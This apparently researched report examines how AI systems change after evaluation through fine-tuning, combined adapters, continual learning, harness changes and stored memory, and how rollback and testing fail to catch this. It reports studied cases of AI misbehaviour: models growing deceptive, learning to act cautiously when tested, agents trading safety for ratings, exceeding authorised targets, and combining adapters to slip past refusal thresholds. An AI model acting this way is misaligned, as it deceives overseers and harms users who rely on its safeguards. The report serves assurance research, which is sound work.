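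They controlled for several ways such a test can mislead. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a second adapter on the same prompts with good answers, so that any difference would come from the answers, not the topic. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. They also measured general ability separately, because a model that has become confused may give bad answers without having acquired bad tendencies.

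They scored each kind of misbehaviour by how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tuning used up. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, then:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. If a model is deceptive on 60% of the relevant items before fine-tuning, a score of 0.425 would mean that the rate rose by 42.5% of the remaining 40 percentage points, to 77%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

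| Model | Overall shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
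| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Model size does not explain the differences. Lost ability may explain some of the deterioration in Ministral-3-14B, but not all of it, because Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and shifted far less. The control adapters caused almost no shift.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B is striking because the adapters trained properly and remained active during the tests. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's unusual design may explain it. In 48 of its 64 layers, the adapters left untouched the part that combines information from different words. If that is right, the model was resistant to this method of fine-tuning, and a developer can learn little from the result about what full retraining would do.

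The refusal column shows that all three Gemma models refused slightly more often even as they became more deceptive, so a developer who checked only refusals would have seen a small improvement. The traditional test of eight open questions tracks the overall amount of misbehaviour fairly well but often misses which kind has changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of zero on those questions, even though the larger test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

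Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the result would vary between training runs. Two language models judged the answers, and only one person checked a sample of their judgements.

### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the safe advice seemed very powerful, because about 40 examples restored good behaviour and the second round of risky advice did not undo it.

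Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. So a developer who tested the repaired model might have concluded that the repair was permanent, when much of its apparent strength came from the length of the answers. The experiment used one model and focused on one subject, although they saw similar trends with medical advice.

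They also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment appears mainly as harmful answers to innocent questions. The model's responses to openly harmful questions hardly change, so a safety test made up of harmful requests can miss it.

Whether bad training affects a model's behaviour depends more on the type of task than on the subject, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). Models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved most when they acted as tutors, including in many subjects they had not trained on. An insurer that has trained an adapter on motor claims should therefore probably test the same kind of task on flood, theft and travel claims before testing other kinds of task.

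### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, which an ordinary company would try to avoid. Harmless data might also weaken a model's safeguards, which is a more practical worry. Domingues and colleagues cite research going back to 2023 in which fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless data made models refuse fewer harmful requests, including when the researchers used LoRA.

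Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two odd but harmless datasets, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones. They collected 1,200 answers from each fine-tuned model and counted how many of the coherent answers were misaligned:

| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned | Share of coherent answers |
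|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

These rates are similar to the 4.01% that other researchers reported for a model trained on deliberately bad code. But nearly a quarter of the answers after the aesthetic training were incoherent, so the training had also damaged the model more generally. Gupta and colleagues argue that such tests do not separate misalignment from lost ability, and that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

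The control adapters in Domingues and colleagues' study were also trained on harmless data, but caused almost no misalignment. The results may differ because the controls learned sensible answers to ordinary prompts, whereas Gupta and colleagues' models learned peculiar tastes. For the invented insurer, this suggests that an adapter trained on well-handled claims carries a low risk of emergent misalignment. It's less reassuring if the old claims files contain many wrong decisions, because incorrect advice is one kind of data that causes it. Either way, the insurer would still need to test refusals separately.

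### Adapters that pass alone and fail together

Engineers sometimes combine adapters by adding their corrections to the same base model. Each adapter may have passed its tests, but those tests did not include the other adapters' corrections.

Two adapters can each pass a safety test alone but fail it together. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal warning score is above 5, and a certain dangerous request scores 10. One adapter lowers the score by 3, to 7, so the model still refuses and passes the test. A second adapter, tested alone, does the same. With both attached, the score is 4 and the model complies. Real models are much more complicated, and the changes adapters make can also interact in ways that do not simply add up.

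Aharon and colleagues tested a real case, though for ability rather than safety. They measured how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved GSM8K problems with each of their four adapters alone, then with all four added at full strength.

| Adapter | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Mathematics | 66.0% |
| Code | 68.5% |
| General language | 65.4% |
| Medical | 72.3% |
| All four together | 60.3% |

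If a company required a score of at least 63%, every adapter would pass alone but the combination would fail. The mathematics and language adapters each lowered the score by about five points and the combination lowered it by about ten, so the losses roughly added up. The drop was larger in programming, where the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, fell from 62.8% to 44.5%, although the code adapter alone had lowered it by only three points.

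When Aharon and colleagues halved each correction before adding it, the mathematics score recovered to 70.5% and the programming score to 56.1%. A similar pattern appeared with two adapters on a Mistral model. Engineers should record the strength of each adapter as part of the configuration, because two systems with the same four adapters can perform quite differently at different strengths.

OpenAI's sycophantic update was the same kind of failure in ordinary training, because adjustments that looked beneficial separately had a bad result when combined. OpenAI tested the combination, but a company that downloads adapters from different developers may be the first to run them together, so if it doesn't test them as a set, probably nobody has.

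### Adapters made for a different base

An adapter is a correction to particular weights and may not work on others. Aharon and colleagues checked this on Hugging Face, where developers share models and adapters. They sampled 40 public adapters for each of two base models. An adapter passed if its settings file named exactly the right base model and its correction was large enough to have a real effect.

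Only six of the 80 adapters passed. Eighteen would not load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 specified a different base model from the one being tested, often an earlier version of it, and 11 made almost no change. The six that passed were all for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and none of the 40 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 passed.

The pass rate of 7.5% is better read as an estimate of how often someone who searches for an adapter by a model's name, and uses a result without checking it, would get a suitable one. It does not show that more than nine in ten public adapters are defective. Many of those that failed would work on the base model they were made for, and the sample was not random, because it came from the website's search results, which favour popular and closely matching items. The sample was also small, at 40 adapters, although samples of the same size for three more base models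 gave similar pass rates of 7.5% to 12.5%.

A quick test is a poor substitute for checking which model an adapter was made for, as one of the unsuitable adapters shows. Its web page offered it for Llama 3.1, but its settings file named Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to their four good adapters, the mathematics score fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Yet on ten short prompts, it had changed the model's output no more than the good adapters did. The researchers attribute the damage to the mismatch. This is plausible, but the adapter also made by far the largest correction of any they measured. Testing it on Llama 3 would help to show whether it causes harm there too.

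An adapter that passes the audit may still be unsafe. Aharon and colleagues point out that it could name the right base model, make a substantial change and still contain a hidden harmful behaviour.

Compatibility also affects the insurer's 864 configurations, which assumed that every adapter works on every snapshot. Suppose the insurer trained all eight adapters on the current snapshot and they don't work reliably on the other two. The current snapshot then has nine usable adapter states, and each of the others has one, with no adapter:

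(9 + 1 + 1) × 32 tool settings = 352 configurations

The insurer has fewer configurations to test, but staff using the trial or rollback snapshot lose the specialised adapters. To offer all eight on all three snapshots, the insurer would have to train 24 adapters. "The flood adapter" would then refer to three sets of weights, each needing its own test results.

### Learning during use

The changes described so far all produce a new fixed version that someone can test, but continual learning may not. Afdideh and colleagues note that the boundary between retraining and continual learning is blurred. A developer who retrains often, in small steps that preserve what the model has already learned, is in effect doing continual learning.

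The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant to show how test results might become outdated even if nobody attacks the system. The assistant becomes better at exploiting software flaws as security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Users object when it refuses requests, often with good reason, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It may even learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

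These are thought experiments, but the second is close to what happened with GPT-4o, where a reward for pleasing users probably made the model too agreeable. Further training may also weaken a model's safety training, because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, and safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else.

The essay mainly proposes a drift limit, under which a regulator would require the model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If the model moved too far, a new assessment would start automatically. Measuring from the tested version matters because small changes could add up if each update were compared only with the previous one. At Cursor's pace of about 34 checkpoints a week, a rule that let each update lower the refusal rate by half a percentage point would allow a fall of 17 points in a week.

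It is hard to choose what to measure. Aharon and colleagues' adapters suggest that distance between weights would work badly, because the language adapter made the smallest correction but caused the largest loss in mathematics. A general measure of changed output could also mislead. On the ten short prompts, the mathematics adapter changed the model's predictions about four times as much as the adapter made for the wrong base. A limit set between the two would have blocked the mathematics adapter and allowed the wrong-base adapter, which did far more damage. Limits on specific behaviours, such as refusals or accuracy on a particular task, would be easier to justify, but they cover only the behaviours someone has thought to measure.

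The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also worries that the model would learn from continuous testing how to pass the tests. Developers could avoid this by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. The results would still describe an older version than the one in use, though perhaps by only a few hours.

The essay also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers could identify the internal features that produce refusals, they could check after each update that those features were still there, which might reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changed. The essay acknowledges that no mature tools for this exist yet. Rao and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution. Earlier research had linked emergent misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of an adapter's weights during training, but Rao and colleagues saw such a turn only in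 the first round of training, and it did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

The essay also suggests keeping logs of what a model learns during use, separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety, and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification. It acknowledges that none of these suggestions is fully developed.

Some of the technology for learning during use already exists in the laboratory. An October 2026 opinion article in Mint describes work that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in June 2025, in which language models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. With this method, a model with one billion weights went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving more than 70%. In another test, a larger model improved more when trained on its own notes than on notes written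 by GPT-4.1. The article points out that a small model could become much more capable this way while staying below regulators' computing thresholds.

Success on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model can learn safely from millions of conversations. Mint reports that the weights of today's models stay fixed after release, and guesses that safety concerns are the main reason companies don't sell models that keep learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the same situation in January. Neither surveyed the companies, so they can't rule out an exception, but there appears to be no public evidence that any widely used frontier model continuously updates its weights from its users' conversations. An outsider would find such updates hard to check for. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 only because OpenAI had kept dated snapshots of both.

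## What changes when tools or memory change, and does rollback undo it?

Changing a system's harness can give it new abilities even if the model's weights stay the same. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, manages its input and carries out its tool calls.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests machine reasoning, measured how much a harness can matter. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

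The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between one request and the next. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the written notes that it has selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, maximum for the Standard harness and high for the Provider Adapter. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

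| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The runs at maximum effort cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

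OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings, which retain reasoning and condense long conversations. With them enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

The Astra comparison changed both features at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of the smaller differences may also be noise, since Astra oddly did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the results don't show how much the adapter would help with open-ended or dangerous work. The results can be used to rank Astra against other models only if the harness is the same. TNW admits that its launch coverage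 set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

The stronger configuration was also harder to inspect, which matters for assurance. A tester can read the notes that Astra keeps in the Standard harness, but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

### A harness can also weaken refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves by changing their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). The researchers call it "misevolution" when this process leads to unintended harm.

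In one experiment, Shao and colleagues kept the weights of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fixed and used an automated search to look for the workflow that best solved ordinary programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best workflow had the model write three answers independently and then select one. When the system was given requests for harmful code, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% before the search to 5.6% after it, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

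The selection step seems to have caused much of the damage, because it tended to choose the more detailed answer. In one case, it chose working malicious code over a harmless simulation. The model was already poor at refusing, so a safer model might have degraded less. But a reviewer would probably have approved this workflow, since generating three answers and choosing the best looks like a routine improvement.

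Test results also depend on which safeguards are running. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks. The test ran without Sol's production safeguards, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Sol would do this with them running.

### How tools and permissions change the cost of a mistake

A new tool can make a system more dangerous even if the model makes no more mistakes than before. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose assessing the whole deployment policy, meaning the rules that determine when a system looks something up, uses its memory, calls a larger model or asks a person. Part of their formula gives the expected cost of failures for each request:

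expected failure cost = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Here p is the probability of one type of failure and L is the damage it causes. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant misreads the policy in 1% of claims. If it can only draft letters, staff catch each mistake and spend £5 worth of time correcting it. If it can use the payment tool without human review, each mistake leads to a wrong payment of £2,000.

Drafting only: 0.01 × £5 = £0.05 per claim

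Paying directly: 0.01 × £2,000 = £20 per claim

The expected cost is 400 times higher, although a test of the model's accuracy would give the same result in both cases. Abbas and colleagues would let an assistant draft an explanation of a refund but require a separate check before it issued the refund. They exclude harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, from the expected cost and cap their probability instead. Otherwise, saving enough staff time could offset a serious privacy risk.

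A wider permission has a similar effect. If the insurer raises the payment tool's limit from £500 to £50,000, the tool and the weights stay the same, but the largest possible mistaken payment rises a hundredfold.

Even the wording of a tool's description matters, because the model uses it to decide when to use the tool and what to enter. Suppose the payment tool's supplier switches the tool from pence to pounds and updates the description, but the insurer's standing instructions still tell the assistant to enter pence. To settle a £250 claim, the assistant follows those instructions and enters 25,000, and the tool pays £25,000. Testing only the model or only the tool would not reveal the problem.

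People can also tamper with tools or their descriptions deliberately. Shao and colleagues gave six models software projects containing hidden malicious code, and the highest rejection rate was only 7.3%. When the researchers told the model with that rate to check for safety first, it rejected 69.0% but still accepted almost a third. An operator would need to check new tools independently of the model that will use them.

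### How stored memory affects an action

Language models do not retain past conversations by themselves. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* explains that developers add a separate module that retrieves earlier interactions. Suppose the claims assistant settles a claim for a burst pipe and gets a high rating from the customer. It writes a short note about what it did, which the module stores.

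When a similar claim arrives a week later, the module converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this list with the lists for the stored notes and retrieves the closest matches. The harness adds those notes to the model's input, and the model considers them when deciding whether to approve the claim.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) identifies a risk in systems that save successful or highly rated work and later retrieve it by similarity. A high rating shows that the customer was pleased, but the decision may still have been wrong. Even if it was right, it may not suit a new claim that resembles the old one.

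Developers have good reasons to use memory anyway. Abbas and colleagues observe that an assistant should remember a user's preference tomorrow, follow a changed policy next week and keep the abilities validated last month. Retraining the weights for every new preference would be slow and could damage those abilities. Memory avoids this retraining, but the system's behaviour may then change after any conversation.

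### Agents that became less safe with experience

Shao and colleagues tested how memory affects a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of ordinary programming tasks three times and wrote down the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, both with and without those strategies.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of earlier actions and ratings, followed by a new request for which the most successful earlier action would be harmful. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance and breathing exercises, but the new patient had been shot. The table also shows the results when they told the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently.

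| Measure | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful coding requests succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe choices in the 40 cases, on average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The coding result is more worrying because the agent had learned its strategies from harmless work. Its refusals fell by 45 percentage points, although many of the requests it no longer refused did not lead to successful harmful code. The comparison doesn't show whether the content of the strategies caused the drop or whether any long passage of programming advice might have made the model more inclined to write code.

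The 40 cases are better evidence that memory can mislead a model than of how often it does, because the researchers wrote the histories and chose requests for which copying the past would be a mistake. Still, the same models made no unsafe choices without the histories. Of the seven models, GPT-5 was the least susceptible and Gemini-2.5-Pro the most. All seven date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

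Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. A good test result at round 50 might therefore reveal little about round 60, though a simulation this small can't establish that sudden collapses are typical. Safety declined more gradually in Shao and colleagues' experiments with models that trained on their own output.

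Agents that write their own tools can save their mistakes and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second task was similar but involved a security risk, such as an archive designed to write files outside the intended folder. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The saved tool was insecure in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

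These figures can't establish whether saving the tools made matters worse, because there is no baseline from agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, and that code might have been just as insecure. Still, the split between the two causes means that approving a tool when an agent creates it would miss almost half of the problems. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool and checking it again when an agent reuses it for something else, but did not test this.

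### Restoring the weights but keeping the memory

Suppose the insurer installs a new snapshot on Monday. The snapshot treats damage from slow leaks as covered, although the policy excludes it. By Wednesday evening it has approved 40 claims for such damage. The customers give high ratings, so the assistant saves notes such as "Slow leak under sink: covered, approve promptly". On Thursday morning a manager notices the mistake, and engineers restore the previous snapshot.

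That afternoon, another claim for a slow leak arrives. The restored snapshot would have rejected it the week before. But the memory module retrieves several of the bad notes because they are the closest matches. The model follows them and approves the claim. The customer gives a high rating, and the assistant saves another bad note.

On Friday, the engineers delete every note that the faulty snapshot wrote. Thursday's note survives, because the restored snapshot wrote it. To find that note, they would need a record of which old notes the model read before it wrote each new one. So the insurer needs to keep the lineage of its memory as well as its weights.

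The engineers could instead restore the entire memory from Sunday. This would remove all the bad notes but also legitimate ones, including one customer's new address and another's request for letters in large print. They would have to recover these separately.

Restoring only the weights also creates a configuration that nobody has tested. The insurer tested the old snapshot with the old memory, but on Thursday it ran the old snapshot with the new memory. The same can happen with other parts of the system:

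| Part | What could go wrong if it stays at the newer version |
|---|---|
| Weights | The original fault remains |
| Adapter | Its correction may not suit the restored weights |
| Instructions | They may refer to tools or abilities that the old version lacks |
| Tool versions and descriptions | The old version may enter information in the wrong form |
| Permissions | The old version may have more power than anyone approved for it |
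| Memory | Bad notes may reproduce the fault |
| Safeguards | Filters adjusted for the new version may miss the old version's mistakes |

If an update changes all seven parts, and each can be old or new, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Only two have been in service, the one before the update and the one after it. A partial rollback produces one of the other 126. Many of these would probably work well enough, but the insurer has no test results for them.

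### OWASP's requirements for rollback and hosted models

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of testable security requirements. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 to critical or high-value systems. OWASP advises most organisations to meet at least Level 2 for systems in production.

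An April 2026 text of the relevant chapter, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, requires systems at Level 2 to restore the "complete model state" atomically, meaning that either every part returns or none does. The requirement lists weights, configurations and dependencies, including adapters and safety models. This would prevent many of the untested combinations, but stored memory is not listed, so the insurer could comply and still approve Thursday's claim.

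Other requirements in the chapter would help. At Level 2, an organisation must keep session data and search indexes separate when it runs several versions in parallel. If the insurer had first trialled the faulty snapshot with a few staff, this separation should have kept the snapshot's notes away from the main version. At Level 3, an emergency shutdown must also cut off access to tools, databases and memory. The standard has a separate chapter on memory security. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes a free OWASP tool that can save and restore an agent's memory.

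The chapter also calls for gradual releases that reverse automatically if measurements such as error rates, delays, safety alerts and failed tool calls cross agreed limits. In the insurer's case, the assistant approved the claims promptly and the payment tool worked, so the measurements might have stayed within those limits, and somebody had to compare the decisions with the policy to find the problem.

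Rollback is harder when another company hosts the model, because the customer may not know which version it is using. The chapter therefore requires organisations to:

- list each hosted model with its provider, identifier and version, where available (Level 1)
- record in their logs the exact identifier that the provider returns, or the fact that it returned none (Level 2)
- repeat their security evaluation after a change of model, version or routing before continuing to use it for high-risk work (Level 2)
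- stop, or obtain explicit approval, if the provider does not reveal enough to verify the model's identity or announce changes (Level 3)

The third item is a clear re-evaluation trigger, which US bank guidance lacks. But OWASP's standard is voluntary and, according to OWASP, not a risk management framework, so an organisation still has to decide which of its work is high-risk. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for finance, has a similar control that requires production applications to request a specific model version. This allows rollback only while the provider keeps the older version available.

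### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring a system changes what it will do next, but does not reverse what it has already done. The insurer has paid 41 invalid claims, including Thursday's. It can ask for the money back, but some customers will have spent it on repairs, and the insurer may decide it has to honour decisions it gave in writing. By the time OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it had already given users bad advice for several days.

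The assistant may also have sent information to other systems. If it reported the approved claims to a reinsurer, restoring its memory would not correct the reinsurer's records. The insurer needs to know what it sent, to whom, and which version produced it. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasts that keeps such records. Each published forecast links to the data and model versions behind it, and the system records when another system confirms receipt. The paper doesn't show how well this works in real use. Even with perfect records, a sender can request a correction or deletion but may not be able to enforce it.

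Published weights are the hardest to roll back. A developer who finds a dangerous fault can remove the download page and release a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old weights can keep using and copying them. The developer also can't switch off a tool or add a filter on somebody else's computer. So the possibility of rollback is a weak reason to accept a risk in weights that a developer intends to publish.

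### An old version in new conditions

A complete rollback can still be unsafe if conditions have changed since the old version was in service. The newer version may have fixed a security flaw that attackers have since learned to exploit, and restoring the old version would bring the flaw back. The insurer may have changed its policy terms, so the old instructions would produce wrong answers for customers. The supplier of the payment tool may have withdrawn the version the old configuration used.

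People's habits change too. Staff might have checked every payment when the old version was new, but now check one in twenty because later versions made fewer mistakes. After a rollback, the old version would make mistakes at its earlier rate, and staff would catch a smaller share of them.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest another problem. Suppose a developer tested a snapshot two years ago and found it too poor at hacking to need special safeguards. If engineers restore the snapshot but keep a newer harness, it may be much better at hacking than the test suggested. Restoring the old harness would avoid this, but that harness may no longer work with current tools. If the developer has published the weights, other people can also build better harnesses for them, even if the developer changes nothing.

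An organisation that relies on an old version as its fallback should therefore test it periodically with current tools, rules and threats. If full tests would take too long during an emergency, the insurer could restore the old version with the payment tool switched off. Until the tests are complete, the assistant could then only draft decisions for staff to check.

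## Why not test every configuration and every update?

Testing every configuration is expensive because showing that failures are rare takes thousands of trials, and each configuration needs its own. Suppose the insurer wants to show that its claims assistant makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of handling n claims without a serious mistake would be 0.999ⁿ. The insurer needs enough claims to bring this chance down to 5%:

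0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 2,995

If the assistant handles 2,995 test claims without a serious mistake, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Doing this for every configuration would take:

2,995 × 864 = 2,587,680 trials

If an expert spent two minutes checking each result, the work would take one person about 48 years. Software could do some of the checking, but each new snapshot would still add 288 configurations and 862,560 trials.

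Even then, the 95% confidence would apply to each configuration separately. If all 864 failed once in every 1,000 claims, about 43 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the insurer could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of error equally among the 864 tests. Each configuration would then need 9,753 trials without a failure, for a total of about 8.4 million trials. The correction remains valid even if related configurations share failures.

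These figures also assume that no test claim fails. An assistant that fails once in 2,000 claims has half the failure rate the insurer allows, but only a 22% chance of handling 2,995 claims without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the test results are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If testers produce 2,995 claims by rewording 300 originals about ten times each, they may learn little more than they would from the 300. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses cautious statistical methods to work out what an assessor can still conclude when the results may be related. The calculation also assumes that the test claims represent the ones the assistant will handle. Testing on claims from a dry summer would reveal little about how the assistant would perform in a winter of floods, and a fraudster will look for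 the kinds of claim the assistant gets wrong.

### Testing pairs of settings

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of configurations to test. In its pairwise form, testers choose configurations so that every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. *FairSense* (2025), which applies the method to fairness in machine-learning systems, gives an example with ten on/off settings, where 12 of the 1,024 possible configurations are enough to cover every pair.

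The insurer has seven settings: the snapshot, the adapter state and the five tools. Each of the three snapshots must appear with each of the nine adapter states, so the insurer needs at least 3 × 9 = 27 configurations. If it chooses the tool settings carefully, the same 27 can also cover every other pair of values. At 2,995 trials each, that is 80,865 trials, about 3% of the full number.

The method works well when faults depend on only one or two settings. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) cites empirical evidence that engineers can gain high assurance about how components fit together without testing every combination.

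But suppose the assistant pays some claims twice when it runs the trial snapshot with the flood adapter and the payment tool on. The trial snapshot and the flood adapter appear together in only one of the 27 configurations. If the payment tool is off in that one, the testers will miss the fault, even though it affects 16 of the 864 configurations. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 configurations, and the testers could still miss faults that depend on four settings.

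For this reason, engineers typically use such designs alongside other methods, such as random sampling, according to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019). The insurer should also test its most heavily used configurations and those that could do the most damage. Passing all 27 tests would not put a statistical limit on the failure rate of the other 837 configurations.

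### Regression tests and tolerated losses

After an update, the insurer may only need to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests based on important tasks and past failures. Software reruns the tests whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document retrieval method changes, and after major changes to the documents themselves. The new answers may be worded differently but must not contain new factual errors or weaker refusals.

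Developers often tolerate a small loss, because no test can show that two versions are exactly equal. Suppose the insurer will accept a fall in accuracy of up to 5 percentage points, but the new version is really 20 points worse. The test is small, with a standard error of 10 points, so its result could easily be 10 points too high or too low. The insurer could use either of two rules:

- release the new version unless the test shows that the loss is greater than 5 points
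- release it only if the test shows that the loss is no greater than 5 points

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) works through these figures, assuming normally distributed errors and 95% confidence. The first rule releases the bad version 55.8% of the time, and the second 0.083%. Under the first rule, a developer can make a bad version more likely to pass by running a smaller test.

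Under the second rule, called a non-inferiority test, a version exactly as good as the old one would pass the same small test only about 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 25 times as many test cases.

An acceptable average can also hide new mistakes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that an updated model can be more accurate on average but still get some questions wrong that the old version got right. Across six benchmarks, no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which questions. If the insurer particularly wants to avoid mistakes in injury claims, it needs to test those claims separately.

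### How small losses add up

In drug testing, "bio-creep" is the gradual decline that can result from comparing each version only with the one before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses patients in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update could lose up to 5 percentage points on one measure if it improved the other.

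In one simulation, the developer's proposals gradually got worse. In another, they improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Approval policy | Proposals gradually get worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
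| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each proposal with the last approved version allowed a large decline in the first simulation but worked well in the second. Comparing it only with the first version prevented most of that decline but allowed later improvements to be lost. Comparing it with every approved version, while also limiting the expected number of bad approvals, worked well in both simulations.

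However, that policy approved updates more slowly when every proposal was a large improvement, so its average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753, against 0.771 for comparison with the last approved version. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, it ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, whereas never updating would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) identifies the same weakness in earlier approval tests of this kind, whose guarantees require independent data from the same distribution throughout. An insurer whose claims change with the seasons would have trouble meeting that condition.

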